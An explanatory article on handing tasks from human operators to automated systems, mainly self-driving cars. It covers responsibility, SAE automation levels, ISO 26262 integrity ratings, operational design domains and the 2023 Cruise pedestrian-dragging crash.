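# Moving tasks from human operators to autonomous systems: who is responsible, and how performance is specified

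## What it means to hand a function to a machine

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. In transport and medicine, much of that work consists of functions, which are things a person or machine must achieve for an operation to be safe or useful, such as holding a car in its lane, keeping two ships apart or noticing that a patient has stopped breathing. The operator is the person who performs or supervises the operation, on board or from a distance. When a machine takes over a function, the function must still be performed, but the change raises questions that seldom needed an answer while a trained person did the job: what exactly the machine must do, how well, in which conditions, and who steps in when it can't.

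Engineers and regulators have taken these questions furthest for road vehicles, where they already concern many people. In China, systems that steer and control speed under constant driver supervision have reached a penetration rate of 70.5 percent in passenger vehicles, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). In June, regulators approved the first global technical regulation for automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

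Drivers of two automated cars can have different jobs even though a passenger might not notice any difference in the steering. Both cars may stay in the middle of a motorway lane, at a steady distance from the car in front, but one driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car when it errs, while the other may look away until an alert sounds.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

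In everyday speech, "the driver is in control" and "the driver is responsible" mean nearly the same thing. Human-factors researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project that put highly automated driving into demonstrator vehicles from makers such as Volkswagen and Volvo, found it more useful to distinguish four ideas.

Control means influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controlling party prefers. It normally requires a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result. A driver who looks at her phone breaks this loop even if her hands stay on the wheel, because she isn't watching the road. Ability means having the skill and the means, including time, to exercise control properly. Even an excellent driver is unable to avoid a crash if she needs two seconds to react and has half a second of warning.

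Authority is what an actor is permitted to do. Designers usually grant it in advance, and it has two layers: permission to steer and permission to change who steers. In HAVEit's normal driving mode, the driver could switch freely between degrees of automation, while the automation could only propose a switch. Responsibility is assigned to a person beforehand so that she will act properly, and others judge afterwards whether she did. Her own sense of what she had to do may differ from the standard they apply.

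The researchers put these ideas in an order. For any portion of the driving,

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they are not allowed to do or cannot do, and unwise to give them authority over tasks they cannot perform. When a parent crosses a busy road with a small child, the parent decides when to cross and carries the whole responsibility because the child judges traffic badly. The researchers call an arrangement consistent when it meets these conditions and assigns more of the responsibility to whoever had more of the control. The driver and the car cannot make the arrangement consistent during a trip. Developers settle most of it beforehand, and investigators or courts revisit it after an accident.

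The worst violation would be a machine that does all the controlling while a person keeps all the responsibility. Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argues for keeping people in charge of automated tools, describes a messier real case in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system, MCAS, that depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, left the system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. The pilots were still responsible for the aircraft, but by the researchers' definitions they lacked ability, because ability includes knowing what one is dealing with.

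The supervised lane-keeping car can produce the same mismatch slowly. The driver is responsible for watching the road, but she has nothing to do for an hour and her attention drifts. Shneiderman notes that critics of automation commonly find that people spend more effort monitoring the machine and often perform worse. Whether a particular driver can still catch an error after forty minutes is an empirical question that the owner's manual can't settle. Confusion about who is doing what makes things worse. If the driver believes the car is steering but its software has registered a handover to her, neither is steering. The HAVEit engineers therefore let the automation withdraw only on clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel.

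They also deliberately accepted one inconsistency. When an emergency left the driver too little time to react, the automation took over, but the driver could still override it, even though she was by then less able to respond than the automation. Liability law and regulation at the time required that she keep this override.

People use "responsibility" to mean three things. Role responsibility is the duty to perform a function. Moral blame is the judgment, after something has gone wrong, that a person fell short of what others could fairly expect of her. Legal liability is the obligation under a country's rules to pay or to bear a penalty. A court may split this liability among an operator, an employer and a manufacturer.

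### Scales of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels running from human control to computer autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that the levels describe a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, stopping and intervening in the machine's behaviour. Sheridan later said he was somewhat surprised by how seriously people had taken the published descriptions. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lane-departure warning automates the first two and leaves the steering to the driver.

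Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he cites the car industry's levels of automation as an example. The objection is strong for a surgical robot, which automates a good deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. It is weaker for the lane-keeping car, because the driver either has to watch the road or doesn't, whether automation and human control are measured on one axis or two.

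SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the car industry's levels in 2014. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers how the scale has evolved and the criticism it has attracted. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses a few exact definitions to sort driving features by who performs which part of the driving. SAE International avoids the word "control" for the roles of driver and machine because lawyers and control engineers mean unrelated things by it.

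SAE International defines the **dynamic driving task** as all the real-time work of driving in traffic, both operational (split-second corrections of steering and speed) and tactical (such as deciding when to overtake). It has six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or departure time is strategic and falls outside the task. An **automated driving system** is hardware and software that can together perform the entire task on a sustained basis.

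The **operational design domain** is the set of operating conditions for which the makers designed a system or feature. It includes limits on weather, place and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. For the lane-keeping car, it might be motorways in fair weather with good lane markings. Each feature has only one such domain, however many variables define it, and standards bodies have drawn up taxonomies of those variables. An **operational envelope** combines this domain with the division of tasks between people and automation.

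**Fallback** is the response to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably, or to the car leaving its operational design domain. A person performing the fallback may simply drive on, or may bring the car to a **minimal risk condition**, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A system performing the fallback can only try to reach a minimal risk condition, by stopping on the hard shoulder or, less desirably, in the lane. A **takeover request** is the system's alert that a person should now perform the fallback. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and some regulations call it a "transition demand".

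With these terms the 2021 levels fit in a small table.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
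| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The lane-keeping car could be at almost any level, depending on what else it can do. If it only nudges the wheel when the car drifts towards the line, it is at Level 0, because momentary help does not count as driving automation. If it centres itself continuously while the driver works the pedals, it is at Level 1. If it also has cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, it is at Level 2. At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat could be asleep when the motorway ends, and the car would bring itself to a minimal risk condition. At Level 5, the car is no longer restricted to motorways and can drive anywhere a typically skilled person reasonably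 could.

### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

At Level 2 the machine already steers and brakes, and at Level 3 it also takes over watching the road. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road, so the design depends on a driver who sees them. Automotive safety analysts use the term **controllability** for how likely the people involved are to avert harm after a malfunction, and Level 2 depends heavily on it. In a chart for the general public, SAE International (2021) describes the driver's duty at Level 2 as "You must constantly supervise these support features" and at Level 3 as "When the feature requests, you must drive".

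The person at Level 3 must stay receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring. SAE International compares it to noticing a fire alarm, which people do without listening out for one. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, she should feel it and intervene even without an alert, but she isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

A feature's level of automation may not be visible in the hardware, because one driving automation system can provide a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking using much of the same equipment and software. No set of tests can conclusively establish the level either. The manufacturer assigns it according to what the feature was designed to do. A Level 4 prototype therefore remains at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 user who falls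 asleep in the driver's seat still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

The levels are far from guaranteeing the consistency that the HAVEit researchers wanted, as the sleeping user shows. She keeps her role responsibility, because neglecting a duty does not cancel it, but she has no ability to carry it out. An alert user can face a milder form of the same problem. After a takeover request, a Level 3 system can go on driving for "at least several seconds", and SAE International requires the request to come in sufficient time but does not specify how long that is. Whether the time is sufficient depends on two quantities. The **response deadline** is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without a person. The **maximum response time** is the longest time a person needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and act. If the car can drive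 safely alone for six seconds and a slow user needs ten, she is responsible for the last four seconds before she is able to take over.

Inagaki and Sheridan have criticized the Level 3 definition on related grounds. In introducing that critique, Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh write that the definition carries risks for drivers and manufacturers. Inagaki and Sheridan propose a method for designing an optimal takeover request, and they think Level 3 with such a request should no longer be called simply "conditional driving automation".

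### Who performs a function, and how well

A buyer who knows that a car is at Level 3 knows who has to watch the road, but not how well the car performs. SAE International's taxonomy imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of performance, so a feature can't be called unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. A new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes the levels more plainly and includes a note that the document is not a safety standard.

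A higher level of automation does not mean a harder task either. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks that keep out traffic and weather. A Level 3 car on open roads in the rain has a much harder task.

Goodrich and colleagues find the same gap in Sheridan's levels, which take some capability for granted without stating it. They propose to measure the missing part. Take every course of events that a machine's algorithm can produce from any starting state within a time limit, and call this set the behaviour potential, BP. The courses that pass through a goal state in time form the success potential, SP. Then

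fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

where the bars stand for the size of a set. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool, with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, scores one: it always succeeds without help, though it can do very little. At the other end is a simulated robot that had to cross a grid with narrow passages and moved in the intended direction only 40 percent of the time. Its program was optimal for the rewards on offer. The robot hovered near its starting corner all the same, because the passages threatened collisions and the reward for arriving was too weak to pull it through. No person interfered with it at any point, so on a scale of who does what it would rank as highly autonomous.

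The ratio's usefulness depends on its inputs, and somebody has to decide what counts as a goal state for the lane-keeping car. Staying between the lines is a poor goal when a lorry is drifting across them. A plain count also gives a scraped mirror the same weight as a fatal crash.

Regulators have mostly chosen to compare systems with human drivers instead. Global Times reports that China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. The requirement needs much more detail before anyone can test a car against it. One tool for this is a **reference driver model**, a computable description of a human driver that engineers use to judge which collisions a system should avoid. The Chinese ministry will combine tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's capabilities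 and a review of its **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

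## Why removing the operator forces a written specification

A competent and attentive driver does many things that no manufacturer has ever asked of her in writing. She waits for a child to buckle up, pulls over when she smells burning, and gets out to look when she has hit something. While she is in the car, the manufacturer can leave all of this to her. The argument for a written specification starts from what happens to these jobs when she leaves:

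1. Designers of conventional machines specify the equipment and leave the operator to supply whatever else the operation needs.
2. Safety analysts count on the operator when they decide how dependable the equipment must be.
3. They can no longer count on her once she has gone.
4. Nobody can verify a function, or make anyone responsible for it, without stating what counts as performing it.
5. Whoever removes the operator therefore has to write down the functions she supplied and the performance each of them needs.

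A company can remove the driver without writing a specification. Its software will still do something after a crash, but nobody will have decided beforehand whether that response is acceptable, and the company will have no way to show that it is.

### What the operator supplied

Lee and Seppelt argue in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that designers often underestimate what people contribute to a task, especially their ability to compensate for the unexpected. Some of this work is too informal to appear in a job description. For example, mariners who plot positions on a paper chart also check each other's work, share their doubts and train one another. Paper mill operators relied on the vibrations, sounds and smells of the plant floor, and lost these cues when automation moved them into a control room.

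On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the GPS signal failed and the navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted miles away. The crew missed lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and the ship ran aground. An informal safeguard can therefore be lost while the operators are still aboard. Lee and Seppelt conclude that designers should plan the machine and the operator's job together. The maker of a car that drives with no one inside must also find someone or something else to do that job.

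*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists what engineers should consider when they validate an autonomous road vehicle, and much of the list is work that a human driver does in the background. The car may be overloaded or have its weight on one side, its tyres may be bald or soft, and mud may cover a sensor. The list also includes police pull-overs, civilians directing traffic and passengers in distress. Several of these duties fall outside the six parts of the dynamic driving task, so a system could perform that whole task flawlessly and still set off with an unbelted child inside and a loose ladder on the roof.

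| Duty | What a driver does without instructions | What someone must state once she has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Sees that the car sits low or that something is loose | The weight limits, and who checks before departure |
| Passengers | Waits until everyone has a belt on | Whether the car may move with a belt open, and what it does if someone unbuckles at speed |
| Smoke | Smells it, stops and gets everyone out | Which sensor detects it, at what threshold, and where the car stops |
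| Police | Recognises the officer and pulls over | Which signals count, and who speaks to the officer |
| After a crash | Stops, looks and calls for help | When the car may move again, and who calls an ambulance |

The machine does not have to take over every task listed. A depot worker can check the tyres, and a remote operator can phone for an ambulance. But the depot worker will not check the tyres unless someone has told her that this is now her job.

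### How safety analysts take credit for a driver

Safety analysts explicitly count on the driver. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazardous malfunction on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood that the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with higher levels requiring more rigorous development, or a "QM" rating, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

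Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the standard's table. For the worst injuries, S3, it reads:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

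Each level in the table, including those for milder injuries, can be found by adding the three class numbers, provided none is zero. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. At S3 and E4, a malfunction that the driver can simply control scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is B. Without a driver's help, it scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is D. Severity and exposure are unchanged, but the required level rises by two steps because analysts can't expect anyone to catch the error. An easy recovery by the driver lowers the required level as much as cutting the exposure from high to low.

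Becker and colleagues, working for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, applied the method to a generic version of the lane-keeping car. One hazard was that the system would steer too little and the car would leave its lane. They rated this hazard B at Level 1 and at Level 2 if the design kept the driver engaged, but D at Level 2 if the driver might not be watching, and D at every higher level. Sudden loss of the system, a bad handover, and interference with other systems in the car showed the same jump. The exception was steering too much, which they rated D throughout. They gave no credit for the driver in that case, presumably because even an alert driver may have no time to correct a sharp swerve.

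Safety analysts cannot always count on a driver who is still in the car. In one study that Becker and colleagues cite, disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and their cars strayed up to about a metre out of the lane. Other research suggested that drivers needed about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. The analysts therefore stopped assuming that a Level 2 driver could always take over immediately.

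Their D ratings at Levels 4 and 5 are less firmly grounded than they look in the table. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for these vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel, so Becker and colleagues chose the most conservative class. They also assumed that no other system in the car would step in. The standard's definition of controllability covers everyone involved, including a pedestrian who might jump aside, so removing the driver takes away the person most likely to help but does not logically reduce controllability to zero.

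Removing the driver also changes what the equipment must do. A lane-keeping system that detects a fault can warn an alert driver and switch itself off. If nobody is ready to steer, switching off is dangerous, so the system has to keep working after the fault, for example by comparing the outputs of three controllers and ignoring any that disagrees with the other two. Becker and colleagues specified five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements for their generic system.

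Koopman and Fratrik extend the point from integrity levels to fault handling. They write that, to the extent that safety standards have relied on a human driver to help cope with a fault, the automation must take over that role. At Level 3, the safety design relies on the user to feel a burst tyre pull the car to the left. At Level 4, the automation has to detect the burst, keep the car straight, and decide where to stop. An ASIL governs how rigorously engineers develop a function that someone has already specified, so a higher ASIL does not by itself add any of these functions.

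### Stating what counts as success

In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) use lane-keeping to show why performance needs a number. A regulator could require a car to stay within 4 percent of the lane's width, or within 20 percent, which in a 3.5-metre lane is 14 or 70 centimetres. A car that wanders by half a metre would fail the stricter requirement but pass the looser one, so no one can say whether it passes until someone chooses between them.

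They score the reliability of each capability by comparing the spread of errors that the requirement allows with the spread that engineers measure:

reliability = σ²(required) / σ²(actual),

where σ² is the variance of the error. The score is zero whenever the actual variance exceeds the required one. If the requirement allows a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the car achieves 10, it scores 4. At 25 centimetres it scores nothing, however good its sensors are.

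The formula suits lane-keeping much better than noticing that a passenger is ill. But leaving a duty vague still causes problems. A contractor who agrees to "deal with crashes" from a remote centre can't decide how many staff to hire until someone specifies how fast they must respond. If they respond slowly, nobody can show that the contractor broke the agreement.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries. The car had no safety driver, and nobody was continuously supervising it remotely.

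Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

The woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal about eight seconds before the Cruise car hit her. While she crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, carried her forward, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The Cruise car's software commanded braking half a second later. The car hit her at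 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped, then about a twentieth of a second later started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath it, and reached 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a tyre on her leg.

Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. That classification triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

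Cruise had given the car the usual fallback for a crash, which was to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic, but the car had no effective condition on moving at all. According to Exponent, the software's response to a collision treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. So even on the software's mistaken reading, the car had hit something it was supposed to treat as a person, yet it could still drive off at once. The dragging would have been prevented by better perception, or by a short requirement that the car, after hitting anything that might be a person, stay put until someone has established where that person is. Koopman recommends much the same, including a brief wait for remote staff. The wait would block a lane, and he suggests that public anger over stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged the choice to move out of traffic instead. Because of redactions in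 Exponent's report, it is unclear what Cruise's internal requirements contained.

The emergency call supports the argument more directly. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the emergency services, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander made the call. A human driver would have known that she was responsible for calling, but Cruise seems not to have given anyone that responsibility.

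The collision also shows why the standard needs to be settled in advance. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver, who needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and over a second more to brake, would probably have hit her. Cruise told the public that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is fair if the car is judged by human reaction times but wrong if it is judged by what its brakes could do. Koopman complains that Exponent's account switches between these two standards, and no one can decide whether the car failed without first choosing one.

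The car's design did not cope with the situation, and ISO 26262 might not have exposed this problem. The standard rates malfunctions, and Koopman notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

The police considered the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault, and also cited the pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It alleged that at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise had not disclosed the pullover, which had increased the risk of further injury. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before Cruise met with officials that day. In those meetings, staff relied on a video, played over connections that kept failing, and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead regulators. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

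Quinn Emanuel's findings warrant some caution because its clients were Cruise and General Motors, it interviewed no regulators, and it did not cover safety engineering. Smith (2024) points out that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman co-wrote the list of driver duties above, so his reading of the crash is not an independent check on the argument. Exponent's remark about the alert driver is stronger evidence because it was unwelcome to the client who paid for it.

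### Objections

Machines need a written specification of a kind human drivers have never met, because traffic law and driving tests rely on judgment that people are expected to have already. California's vehicle code tells a driver who approaches a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and reduce her speed, but it leaves her to work out what due care involves. A driving examiner tests a few skills and assumes the candidate won't drive away with someone under the car. The Cruise car braked hard for an object it couldn't identify and moved off a moment after running it over, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Passing the human test is therefore weaker evidence of safe driving for a machine than for a person.

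A long safety record could at least partly justify trust without a specification. The woman's injury was the first to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars, according to Quinn Emanuel. That record provides evidence about ordinary traffic but almost none about what the cars would do with a person trapped underneath, since that situation had presumably never arisen.

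A requirement on the result does not depend on how engineers achieve it, so it can apply to machine learning too. Gyagenda and Roth make this point about lane-keeping, where the same tolerance applies whatever technology does the tracking. Engineers who train a network on examples never write down what a pedestrian looks like or how she is likely to walk, and the Cruise car used a learned model to predict that the pedestrian would clear its lane. A test team could still check such a system against the rule that it must not speed up towards a person in its lane.

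The same difficulty arises when engineers turn "detect pedestrians" into requirements for training data. ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, still lacks explicit support for managing datasets, and Rabe (2026) finds the same limitation in the aviation software standard DO-178C. Europe's aviation regulator has published 72 objectives for approving systems based on machine learning, but Rabe still sees no comprehensive solution across industries. For a judgment such as whether a passenger is in distress, labelled examples may be the closest anyone can get to a specification, and someone still has to choose them and take responsibility for the choice.

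The most serious objection is that nobody can write a complete specification for an open world. Koopman and Fratrik concede that any list like theirs is unlikely to be complete. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that formal descriptions of where a system will operate depend on human understanding of how conditions vary. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical", so they would probably not have included it in a specification.

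A specification can't list every situation, but a requirement doesn't have to name the situations it covers. A rule against moving until someone has located the person covers the woman trapped under the Cruise car, however she got there. Engineers can also require general checks for trouble that nobody foresaw, and one of these eventually stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the movement, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the accumulated mismatch put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. Without that check, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. The check didn't have to recognize a trapped pedestrian, but it took effect only about four seconds after the dragging began.

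## Defining the conditions in which the system is responsible

Designers can cope with an open world by using general rules or by limiting the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The system is responsible for driving only within that domain, so someone has to decide what happens when the car reaches its limits.

### Writing the domain down

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives manufacturers a common list of attributes for describing a domain and a format for setting limits on them. The list has three main headings. Scenery is everything that stays in place: the type of road, its lanes, edges, signs and surface, the junctions, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the data links available to the car). Dynamic elements are the other road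 users and the car itself.

The list developed from BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), a British specification. Its successor, *PAS 1883* (2025), gives guidance on writing domains under the ISO standard.

Whoever writes a domain can include a value, exclude it, or allow it on a condition. ISO wants the boundaries to be objective, because people can argue about "light rain" in a way that they can't argue about 5 millimetres an hour. Suppose the lane-keeping car has a Level 3 motorway feature. A short version of its domain might look like this, with limits invented for the example:

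| Heading | Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorways with a central barrier | All other roads |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Missing on either side |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet | Standing water, snow, ice |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | None | Roadworks |
| Environment | Air temperature | Above 3 °C | 3 °C and below |
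| Environment | Rainfall | Up to 5 mm an hour | More than 5 mm an hour |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m | Fog, smoke or spray that cuts it below 200 m |
| Environment | Connectivity | Satellite positioning | Loss of signal for over 10 seconds |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles | Pedestrians, cyclists, animals |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 100 km/h | Above 100 km/h |

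A conditional line could add that in more than 2 mm of rain an hour, the car may go no faster than 80 km/h.

### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this into mathematical form. Take a list of attributes, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of values they can have. The operational domain, OD, contains every combination of values:

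OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

A statement compares one attribute with a value, as in "road type = motorway". A specification joins statements with "and" and "not". The operational design domain, ODD, is the part of OD that satisfies the specification:

ODD = {x ∈ OD : x satisfies the specification}.

Shakeri's example is a system for motorways closed to pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. With three road types and a yes-or-no attribute for pedestrians, the OD has six combinations, ignoring speed. Only one of them, a motorway with no pedestrian, is inside the ODD. The conditional line about rain fits the same grammar because it excludes one combination, more than 2 mm of rain with a speed above 80 km/h.

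Even in this small example, the verbal and formal definitions of the domain differ. The verbal definition describes a road where pedestrians are not allowed, but the formal attribute records whether a pedestrian is present. If a stranded motorist walks along the carriageway, the car is still inside the domain under the verbal definition but outside it under the formal one. The "pedestrians" entry in the sample table has the same ambiguity.

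A specification may also leave an attribute out. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the domain then includes every value of that attribute, so a specification that doesn't mention smoke allows driving through it. The opposite convention would exclude whatever the specification doesn't mention. The choice determines who bears the consequences of an oversight, and a reader can't tell from the limits alone which convention the manufacturer intended.

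The ODD describes the conditions engineers designed the system for. ISO distinguishes it from the **target operational domain**, the conditions where someone intends to use the system, and the **current operational domain**, the conditions around the car right now. For example, a commuter's motorway route might have roadworks near the end, which are part of the target domain but outside the sample ODD. Ten kilometres earlier, on a clear and dry stretch, the current conditions are within the ODD, so the feature may drive there even though it can't drive the whole route.

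A planner would like the operational design domain (ODD) to contain the entire target domain, and ISO expects this of a system that operates there. But ISO also accepts that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, in which case the manufacturer needs other measures to limit the risk. ISO adds that no practical definition of the ODD covers everything a car may meet, so the car needs a fallback for leaving the ODD.

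### Where the complexity comes from

Twelve attributes with four values each combine in 4¹² = 16,777,216 ways. At one minute per test, a car would need about 32 years of non-stop driving to try each combination once. Some combinations are impossible, such as snow at 25 °C, and many make no difference to the car. But four values describe an attribute like rainfall only coarsely, and a thirteenth attribute with four values would raise the total to 67 million.

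Human drivers face the same combinations of conditions as automated vehicles, but driving tests leave nearly all of them to the driver's judgment. Engineers can't rely on software's judgment in the same way, because a camera that works in rain and in darkness might still fail when headlights reflect off a wet road. Most of the added complexity comes from having to produce evidence of how the system handles these combinations.

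Koopman and Fratrik describe the situations for which engineers validate a car as combinations of four things: the operating conditions (the operational design domain), the objects and events the car must detect and respond to, the manoeuvre, and any fault. Including ten possible faults, one at a time, and the case with no fault multiplies 16.8 million combinations by eleven, giving about 185 million.

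Much of their inventory is easy to leave out because it describes neither the road nor the weather. Some items are ordinary limits of a working vehicle, which handles differently when it tows a trailer, hauls a half-filled tank of liquid, or has four-wheel drive engaged. Vehicles that travel as a linked group have abilities that each one lacks alone. Other items concern information, such as an out-of-date map, a corrupted message from another car, or biased training data.

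The faults include salt spray and smashed insects on a sensor, scratches and ageing, and a camera that has lost its calibration because of a bent bracket. Koopman and Fratrik also list faults that the diagnostics miss, and ask how a component should rejoin the system after it recovers. Several of these faults change what the car can do while the written domain stays the same. A car that handled 5 mm of rain an hour in the morning may not handle it in the evening, after insects have covered a sensor.

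### Reducing the number of combinations

Narrowing the domain has the largest effect for the least engineering. If each of the twelve attributes keeps two of its four values, 4,096 combinations remain. But people who want to travel lose service outside the narrower domain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, provided over half a million trips a week in the spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In November, during Thanksgiving week, it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of forecast storms and did not say when it would resume. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quoted the company's explanation: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads."

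Engineers can also split the domain into modes with separate requirements. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives the example of a Level 4 parking feature that may operate only within the digital boundary of a campus. Splitting reduces the total number of combinations only when a mode makes some attributes irrelevant. If only seven of the twelve attributes matter to a slow parking feature, it has 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Four modes, one for each type of road, still have 4 × 4¹¹ combinations in total, the original 16.8 million. Modes also add requirements, because five modes have 20 possible switches from one to another, and someone has to specify when the car may make each one.

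A mode can also be a response to damage. Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, describe a car that can brake with a force of up to 3 kilonewtons, while its domain calls for up to 2. A fault reduces the available force to 1.5, and the engineers shrink the domain so that it calls for no more than 0.98. The car must then drive more slowly, because it needs a distance of

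s = v² / 2a

to stop from speed v at deceleration a. For the same stopping distance, a car that has 49 percent of its former braking force can go at 70 percent of its former speed, or 70 km/h instead of 100. (The slides call the loss of speed proportional to the loss of force, but their own formula gives a square root.) The passenger arrives late instead of waiting on the hard shoulder, provided the car has measured its weakened brakes correctly.

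Testers can run fewer tests by covering combinations of only a few attributes at a time. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 1,056, of which a single test covers 66. At least 16 tests are necessary, and 108 are always enough, because testers can always choose a next test that covers at least a sixteenth of the remaining combinations. By the same reasoning, 607 tests are enough for every combination of three attributes. Both totals are far below the 16.8 million tests needed to cover every combination of all twelve, but a suite built for pairs may miss a failure that occurs only when a flooded lane, a fast road and darkness are present together. It also can't find a failure that depends on an unlisted attribute.

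Another response is to have the car compare its current conditions with the specification while it drives, and start a fallback when they no longer match. This requires sensors for every limit, and someone has to choose the thresholds. If the fallback starts too readily, the car stops in traffic while it is still within its domain. ISO 34503 sets no requirements for this monitoring, so each manufacturer decides much of how it works.

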